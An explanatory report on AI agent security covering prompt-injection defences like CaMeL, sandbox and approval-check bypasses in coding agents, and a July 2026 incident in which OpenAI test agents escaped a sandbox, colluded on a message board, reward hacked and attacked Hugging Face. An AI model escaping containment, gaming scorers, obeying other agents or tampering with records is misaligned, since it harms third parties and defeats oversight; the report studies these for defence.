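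So the policies seem to halve the work that CaMeL completes while stopping a handful of attacks. They look far more useful against false data. Without policies, CaMeL only reduced the success rate of those attacks from 49.1% to 25%, because the planted text still caused the reader to extract wrong values. CaMeL's strictest setting reduced the rate to zero, but its normal setting only reduced it to 23.1%. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the labels from values the reader had extracted, and they reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

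GPT-5.2 resisted 99.8% of AgentDojo's fixed injections on its own, so CaMeL has little left to prevent when a strong model faces only those attacks. The argument for CaMeL is that adaptive attackers can keep improving an injection's wording, which doesn't help them if the planner never reads it.

### Policies and plans that people can't write in advance

Someone has to write a policy for every tool in CaMeL. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They give little direct evidence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies partly because any choice of rules would have been arbitrary. Models can write the rules instead, as in Progent. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Progent kept task completion at 81.4% but let 22.2% of the false-data attacks through.

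Tasks that can't be planned without reading the data are a harder problem. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the planner wrote a program that turned whatever the file requested into the matching tool call. This gave control back to whoever had written the file, and the injection succeeded.

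Letting the data determine what to do is risky for ordinary agents too. *AutoDojo* sorted the banking tasks by how much the user had left for the agent to decide. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, its attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the tasks that left the most to the agent and 13.9% of the time on those the user had fully specified.

Much programming work is open in the same way. An agent fixing a failed test has to read the error message before deciding what to change, and that message may contain text from a stranger's code. A planner that can't see the message can prepare only for errors it has anticipated. AgentDojo has no programming tasks, so CaMeL's scores on it are weak evidence of how well CaMeL would work in a coding agent.

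*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to a similarly unpredictable job, operating a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with a branch for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. With the strongest models, the agent kept at most 57% of its usual performance.

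Having so many branches also gives attackers more to choose from. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The attack left the plan intact because the program already contained a legitimate step for dismissing cookie notices. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence at this level can only make the attack less likely.

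### Leaks that labels miss

A program can reveal a secret without sending it. For example, a program could request a harmless web page once for every thousand dollars in a bank account. None of the requests contains the balance, but anyone who can see the website's log can count them to estimate it. Tallam and Miller list several such side channels, including how long a program takes and whether it reports an error.

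Garby and colleagues found two leaks of this kind in CaMeL. Suppose a program changes a public setting only when a secret balance is low. Anyone who sees the setting unchanged can infer that the balance is high. CaMeL adds labels only when a step runs, so when the change is skipped, the setting keeps its public label.

The other leak comes from retries. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planner write another, and the loop that manages this is outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. Fourteen answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, because they can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities and there are only 10,000 PINs.

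Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation passes the labels on. They have a computer-checked proof that changing a secret can't change the probabilities of a program's public results, although it can still affect whether the program finishes. Their agent, Randori, avoids CaMeL's retry problem by trying out programs on simulated tools first and using real data only once it has a program that works.

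Randori's planner can also approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance, for example when the user has asked it to pay a bill described in a file. With its checks always on, Randori completed between 65% and 75% of the banking runs, depending on the model, nearly twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever the file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without advance approval, Randori blocked this attack but also couldn't pay genuine bills from a file, because tracking the origin of data can establish that a request came from a file but not that it is genuine.

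### Agents that pass data to other agents

Multi-agent systems can turn data back into instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one in which a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three agents used CaMeL without policies. An instruction planted in the database stayed labelled as data until the coordinator put the summary into its message. The messaging agent treated that message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

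The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. None of the 4,745 attacks on multi-CaMeL succeeded. Its completion rate on the professional tasks was about 3 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeLs.

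Other successors try to make the approach easier to run or to check. TypeGuard and TACIT use the type systems of existing programming languages, which can reject an unsafe program before it runs. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's workplace chat, but that turning on its policies cut the tasks it completed from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. *CapLite* (November 2026) describes a design for small models that doesn't rely on them to write any of their own security rules. It also reports that when eight models were tested with one of AgentDojo's simplest defences, repeating the user's request, attacks still succeeded in 13% of 7,432 cases.

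The evidence for CaMeL and its successors comes from benchmarks, not everyday use, but some products use parts of the same idea. Claude Code's permission classifier, like CaMeL's planner, never receives the results of tool calls. OpenAI's Atlas browser gives the buttons and links on a page random identifiers, so that an attacker can't easily add a fake button with the same identifier as a real one. Choi and colleagues tested a similar measure on AgentDojo by adding random codes to the names of data fields. The agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks, and the success rate of false-data attacks fell from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in an account history, which the agent then included in the total.

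## Sandboxes and permission rules in four coding agents

CaMeL tracks where data came from before letting it into a tool call. The coding agents most programmers use rely on blunter restrictions: rules about which commands can run, requests for the user's approval, and isolation by the operating system. In July 2026, the security company Pillar began publishing ways around these restrictions in four products: Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI (which runs in a terminal), and Google's Antigravity (an editor).

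### Lists, prompts and isolation

Most agents sort commands into three groups, as Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *One Goal, Many Commands*. The harness rejects anything on the denylist, runs anything on the allowlist without asking, and sends every other command to the user or a reviewer model. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a similar scheme in which an administrator can set a whole tool to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny".

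The operating system's restrictions work at a lower level. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can block the request. A sandbox can therefore restrict what a running program tries to do, whereas a command list covers only the command the agent typed.

Many of these protections are off until the user turns them on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, looked for ten kinds of security mechanism in 40 coding agents. They confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had a mechanism, and in 109 of them the user had to enable it. Read-only mode was optional in 30 of the 31 agents that had it. Zhu and colleagues couldn't settle 53% of the questions about closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones, so a buyer may have no way to find out what a product enforces.

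A sandbox may also cover only part of the agent. According to NVIDIA, many agents sandbox the shell commands they run but not their file-editing tools or extensions.

### What each kind of isolation separates

The lightest sandboxes, such as Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, restrict one program and everything it starts. The program still runs on the user's system, and the files it may change are the same files that other programs use.

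A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections. The program can't see the user's home directory unless someone shares it. But containers share the machine's kernel, so they are exposed to its flaws. gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the real one to handle the program's requests. NVIDIA prefers it to a fully shared kernel but warns that its guarantees may be weaker than those of a virtual machine.

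A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that simulates the hardware. Micro virtual machines leave out most of the simulated devices, so they start quickly enough to use for a single task. NVIDIA finds that the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with that of calling the model. It also recommends destroying and rebuilding sandboxes regularly, because passwords and old code build up in them.

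A network allowlist blocks an agent from most of the internet, but it filters only by destination. By default, GitLab's sandbox permits four kinds of destination, all either the local machine or GitLab's own services. An optional setting adds more than 100 domains for downloading software, and GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that an agent could use them to send data out. A permitted service can also have flaws, as InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) points out in discussing OpenAI's July incident.

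Under any kind of isolation, the agent has to be able to change the project, and the developer usually wants those changes in the editor straight away. So both the agent and the developer's own programs usually have access to the project folder. This gives the agent a route to those programs, even from inside a virtual machine if it shares the folder.

### Files that trusted programs run later

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings, four of which use the shared folder. Code editors automatically read project files to find the right version of Python, check the project's history or load its routine tasks. Some of these files contain commands or programs, which the editor runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. An agent following planted instructions can write such a file without breaking any rule, and the editor will run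 it.

Security engineers call the editor in this situation a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. He described a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to a system folder. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, which was in that folder. The user wasn't allowed to write to the billing file but the compiler was, so it overwrote the records. The system correctly checked the compiler's permissions but didn't check those of the user it was acting for.

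| Product | Weakness | Response, according to Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a program that the agent had altered | Fixed, with a public advisory |
| Cursor | File rules missed some version-control settings, and an extension acted on them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0, with a public advisory |
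| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its priority |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach a powerful background service outside the sandbox | Fixed, with one public advisory |
| Codex | The allowlist approved a command by its name and ignored its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
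| Antigravity | The sandbox permitted everything that its authors hadn't thought to forbid | Google accepted the report but lowered its priority |

Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later run, load or treat as safe. This fits the first four rows. The background service is also a confused deputy, but the agent sends it commands directly instead of leaving a file for it. The last two rows are failures of the rules themselves.

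Google lowered the priority of both Antigravity reports because it considered the attacks difficult. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. That is a real obstacle, but programmers download strangers' projects every day, and Cursor fixed similar flaws. Pillar lists no fix for either Antigravity finding. Pillar sells a product that watches for this kind of handoff, so it gains from making the problem sound widespread. It showed that the attacks work but didn't report anyone using them against real users. The fixes and the bounty are still good evidence that the flaws were real.

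Fixing each flaw separately leaves others like it, as Cursor's three similar entries suggest. NVIDIA's rule against agents changing their own configuration files, which users couldn't override, would stop some of these attacks. But it's hard to know which files count, because every new extension may run something from a file that used to be harmless. Pillar also recommends recording whether the user, the downloaded project or the agent created each file. A more direct remedy, which Pillar recommends where possible, is to run the editor's helper programs under the agent's restrictions, so that they have no extra authority to misuse. But some helpers need access that the agent shouldn't have, so developers would lose features or have to grant exceptions.

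### Why rules about commands are weak

A command rule matches the text of a command, so it can miss other commands that do the same harm. Suppose a programmer wants to keep an agent from displaying a file of passwords and blocks the usual commands for showing a file. The agent can still print the passwords with a search tool, a file-comparison program or a short script, because the rule doesn't cover those commands.

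Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects. They used a language model to infer what each list was meant to prevent and to propose other commands with the same effect, then tested those commands in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block what their authors seemed to want blocked. Completing a list would take an average of 217 more commands. Some authors had overlooked obscure commands, while others had left out common ones that have too many harmless uses to block.

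Chen and Lin found a gap in the built-in list of standing permissions that Claude Code's automatic mode is supposed to ignore. They reported it to Anthropic, which had already acknowledged that any such list would be incomplete.

Allowlists are safer than denylists, but many permitted commands have options that change what they do. This is why Codex wrongly approved a command in Pillar's test. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight coding agents for similar mismatches by running commands in an isolated container and comparing their effects with the verdicts of each agent's own checker. All eight checkers approved commands whose effects broke the policy. When two frontier models each operated all eight agents, all 16 combinations produced forbidden effects, 14 of them under rules meant to restrict the agent.

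Li reported the new flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the details while they work on fixes. Public advisories suggest such flaws are common. Li counted 171 advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about commands that got around approval. Ten mainstream agents accounted for 58, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounted for the other 113. These numbers also depend on how hard people looked for flaws, so they are a poor way to rank products.

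Even parsing the command perfectly wouldn't be enough, because the harness doesn't track what a program does after the command starts it. A rule that permits running a project's tests also permits any code in those tests, including code the agent has just added.

Yet command rules did well in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. They ran six agents, all using the model GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks. The materials for each task contained misleading instructions, such as a maintenance guide that presented deleting a queue of jobs as a normal step. Ordinary code checked how much of the user's work the agent had done and how many of the attacker's aims it had achieved. Zhu and colleagues compared the results with each protection on and off.

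| Setting turned on | Change in attacker's aims achieved (percentage points) | Change in user's work completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Command allowlist | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Limits on file locations | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Command denylist | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |

Each setting had its own tasks, so the rows don't show which protection is best. Read-only mode had little to prevent, since the attacks on its tasks achieved only 8.3% of their aims without it. Network isolation reduced completed work so much because the tasks needed the network. Of the 162 checks that agents no longer passed, 161 involved a required connection. Agents completed more work with the denylist because some of the attacks would have spoiled their work, for example by copying a secret key into a report.

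These results are consistent with Chen and Lin's. Zhu and colleagues planted fixed instructions to take particular actions, and a list that blocks those actions stops the attack. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who has read the list, which is realistic because projects often publish it with their code. A denylist therefore helps against accidents and unprepared attackers, but is a poor defence against someone who has studied it. NVIDIA regards command lists as a backup in case the sandbox is set up wrongly.

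Li proposes a stricter method called ShellPlan. In an ordinary agent, the checker and the shell each interpret the text of a command, and they may interpret it differently. ShellPlan translates the command into a plan once, checks the plan and runs exactly that plan. It rejects any syntax it can't analyse and any option it has no description for. In tests, it blocked all 4,174 harmful commands. Agents using it completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 without it, and most of the loss was in smaller models that couldn't adapt to the restrictions. Li designed both the method and the main tests, so someone else needs to try to break ShellPlan to confirm the perfect score.

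### Approval prompts

Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only 3% of the commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Better evidence of carelessness is that Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer of the planted commands as their sessions went on.

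Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject plans more often because a plan involves more decisions they could disagree with, but a plan also explains what the agent intends. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only a one-line command.

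*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given enough information (some reports involved both). A short command can be as hard to review as a long one, because it may run a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

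Many people choose "Always Allow" just to dismiss permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they did this, and only 3 read prompts carefully. That sample is tiny, but Anthropic's much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. In it, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. NVIDIA advises against saving approvals, because a saved approval for a legitimate action can let a later attack through. But following this advice would produce many more prompts, and the number of prompts is a large part of why people stop reading them.

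People also seem to become less careful when they review an agent's finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that, among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time and 35% approved less. The reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which fits habituation better than the other possible explanation, that the code improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver and shouldn't count as evidence of trust.

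### Automatic reviewers and their errors

Claude Code's automatic reviewer works in two stages. A quick check, which errs towards blocking, examines each action that the simpler rules haven't settled. A slower check then reasons about anything the quick check flagged. In 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

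The second stage reduces mistaken blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. The share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% for real dangerous actions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% for invented attempts to leak data. Anthropic accepted this because frequent mistaken blocks would drive users back to working with no checks. It later improved the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a safety company that wrote attacks to defeat it. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

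Claude Code's auto mode did much worse in a harsher test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Researchers gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about jobs such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached its classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the bad actions that did reach it. BestHub is a secondary source, and the researchers used another model to label the actions, with some human checking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, probably the same one, in which automatic permission systems missed some oversteps when prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

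The samples may explain some of the gap between 17% and 70%. The researchers chose vague requests because these are the hardest to judge, so their 70% is probably higher than the rate in everyday use. Anthropic's 17% could be too low, because its 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

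Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. The difference favors the automatic reviewer, but users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injections ten times each on both products. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against the latest Claude models with Claude Code's automatic reviewer, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides very little evidence of how well the reviewer works. Trajectory Labs left out both companies' browser protections,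 and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards.

Any competent reviewer still seems far better than none. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, attackers achieved 95.6% of their aims when the agents approved every action automatically. That fell to 29.2% when a separate, fairly small model reviewed the requests. The reviewer also reduced the share of the user's work that the agents completed from 95.4% to 77.1%.

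### Checks that never run

A guardrail can also fail because the action never passes through it. In the CoreBreak case of August 2026, someone could run an agent's tools without the model taking a turn. A classifier that reads the conversation had nothing to read, and neither refusal training nor a safer model would have helped, because no model was deciding whether to run the tools.

The remedy is to put a check at the tool itself, even if its developers expect only the model to call it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) recommends "complete mediation", which means that every tool call, file access, network request and new program has to pass a check that the agent can't alter. It wants this check to be independent of the agent, citing cases in which agents worked around a restriction to finish an assigned task.

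GitLab's sandbox for agents that work on its servers depends on a separate program. If that program is missing or lacks the permissions it needs, by default the agent runs without the sandbox, and GitLab puts a warning in the job's log. Engineers call this "failing open". The network rules no longer apply either, so the agent can connect to anything its server can reach. A team could lose its sandbox by switching to a different software image for an unrelated reason, and find out only if someone reads the log.

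By default, GitLab keeps work going when something is misconfigured, which is what most customers usually want. Administrators can now choose to have the job fail instead, and individual projects can't override that setting. But GitLab only checks that a program with the right name exists. A project that supplies its own software image controls what that program is, so GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for such a project.

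Yang's AgentTrust reviews tool calls before they run. If its policy check crashes or it can't reach the model that judges ambiguous cases, it holds the action for review. Yang wrote 13 automated tests to make sure this keeps working. But a failure in AgentTrust can halt the agent's work until somebody deals with it.

### Reach and authority

In August 2026, ABC Australia reported that a personal assistant built on Claude had cancelled a stranger's gym reservation without being asked. The agent had discovered that the gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling. It had legitimate access to the system, and CoSAI notes that no isolation boundary would have stopped the cancellation.

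A sandbox controls what an agent can reach. It could have blocked the booking system entirely, but then the agent couldn't have booked a class. The agent needed narrower authority, with permission to change only its own user's reservations. Only the booking system could enforce that reliably, because only it had a record of which reservation belonged to whom. CoSAI therefore wants each permission to specify who the agent is acting for, what it may do, to which resource and under what conditions. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second should get the same authority or less.

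The same gap exists on a developer's machine. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the folder they had been given. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to rename one function, and it also rewrites three others to tidy them. The sandbox permits every edit because they are all inside the project. A rule to prevent this would have to list the lines the agent may change, and the programmer would have to do much of the task to write that list. An automatic reviewer can compare the edits with the request, but Claude Code's reviewer doesn't check edits inside the project, and most of its mistakes come from misjudging what a request covers.

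## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had asked them to. They escaped mainly through flaws in a package server that the sandbox let them use to install software.

### The test and its environment

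The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software. In each task, the agent gets proof that a flaw exists and has to use the flaw to run unauthorised code, despite the defences that real systems use. The agent shows that it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data from the target machine.

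OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. It also ran the tests without its products' system prompts or Auto-review, a second model that checks risky tool calls. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, mostly covered coding work inside the company and didn't cover these tests. The purpose of the tests doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because a monitor that only raises an alarm wouldn't change a model's score.

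The main guardrail was the sandbox. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet connection. The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet, stored them and passed them on to the agents, so it was connected to both the internet and the containers. Many of the agents also shared a login credential, although they were supposed to be working separately.

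Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

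### From a missing file to an intrusion

The first signs came during training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it couldn't open without internet access, though OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents, and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on Artifactory asking if anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a flaw.

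By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules didn't allow. But the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another previously unknown flaw to give the shared credential administrator access. An alert the next day led staff to the test, and they saw the agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. The agents remained active on the server until their activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July.

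After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found evidence that someone had taken over the server. It shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. It also stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and blocked the flaw it had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC).

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine hosting its container and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which the controls had to allow.

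On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

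Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems when an alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory. OpenAI stopped the test, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, but the agents had also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

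### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

Some of these tasks probably can't be solved as intended. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the assigned flaw. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved. If both figures are right, one explanation is that models had completed some of these tasks by other routes, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted because it checked only the flag.

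An agent can get a high score by a route the test's designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a solved task scores 1 and everything else scores 0. On an impossible task, an agent that stops and reports the problem scores 0, while one that tries a forbidden route with a 1% chance of success scores 0.01 on average. Training based only on the score will slowly favour the forbidden route. If an honest report scored 0.2, the forbidden route would have to work more than 20% of the time to score higher on average.

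OpenAI found that its training had rewarded such shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing setup, copied the original and got a high reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and was also rewarded. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

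The ExploitGym runs were tests, so the agents were applying habits from earlier training rather than learning from their scores. That makes the cause harder to remove, because fixing one broken test won't undo a habit that training has reinforced across many tasks.

The agents' persistence made the incident worse. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI can't simply train agents to be less persistent, because customers want agents that keep working on hard problems.

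### What outside investigators found

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

By then the agents hardly needed solutions. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had a universal cheat for ExploitGym, which let them work out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check that they had used the assigned flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting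 their flags, and the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

Wijk and colleagues used a model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most evidently had both motives. The investigators didn't check the labels in detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that many agents continued because of the imagined check, but describes looking up solutions as a primary driver.

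The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board. But of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined it. This figure may exaggerate the influence of the other agents, because most agents on the board were already stuck on impossible tasks and looking for a way to cheat. Some also tried to tamper with the records of their work and succeeded on a small scale.

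Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One stopped for that reason, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to, although no person had approved anything. This resembles prompt injection because the agent treated text from an unverified source as an instruction, but the text came from another agent with much the same goal. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to unofficial channels. A few agents refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics.

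OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They weren't paid, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credit. To read around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

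A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access US air-crash investigators have. Such access would produce better evidence. But the investigators contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive, which is some sign that they were free to disagree with the company.

### The 100-fold claim

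After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the simpler prompts the company uses for research.

A large drop is plausible because OpenAI's product prompts tell the model to stay within bounds, and other models have made fewer forbidden tool calls after a few added sentences about authorisation. But OpenAI gives neither the number of runs nor the rates before and after, so readers can't judge how certain the figure is. The wording "can drop" also suggests the drop was smaller in some conditions.

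It isn't clear what OpenAI tested, either. Its summary refers to the harness for ChatGPT, while its technical report mentions ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. The report also describes the experiments as preliminary. OpenAI doesn't name the model. By 25 July the company had stopped all use of the research model that drove the attack, so the later test may have involved a different one. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

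Even if the figure is right, its effect on an incident like this one is uncertain. Reducing the 700 attackers by a factor of 100 would leave seven. The attack spread because a few agents made discoveries and shared them with hundreds of others, so seven agents might have been enough to start it, or they might never have found each other. A test that counts how often single agents misbehave can't show which would have happened.

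OpenAI also reports that it ran Auto-review on records of the attack, and that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour, so the incident is an easy test for them. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff who traced an alert to the agents let the test continue.

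Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the attack. The classifiers would also have blocked the test. The system prompt and monitoring are more relevant to future testing, because OpenAI could use both and still let agents attack their assigned targets.

### The arithmetic of layered controls

OpenAI had several layers of controls between its agents and the internet, and each layer is supposed to catch what the others miss. If three controls each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01³).

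Now suppose that the three controls rely on the same piece of software, and that once in 1,000 attempts a fault in it disables all of them. If c is the chance of the shared fault and p the chance that each control fails by itself, the total risk is:

c + (1 − c) × p³ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

The risk is now about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. Adding a fourth control that relies on the same software would make almost no difference, but adding an independent one that also fails once in 100 attempts would reduce the risk to about 1 in 100,000.

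Artifactory was this kind of shared software. The network rules had to let agents reach it from inside their containers, and runs that were supposed to be separate all used it. A flaw in Artifactory could therefore break the network isolation, and its storage broke the separation between agents. The shared credential made this worse, because every agent that had it could read and post to the same message board.

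The repair in early July fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, but agents could still leave messages on the new server without logging in. OpenAI also blocked a known flaw, but by 13 July agents had found at least three other, previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. The server was still the only route that every layer permitted.

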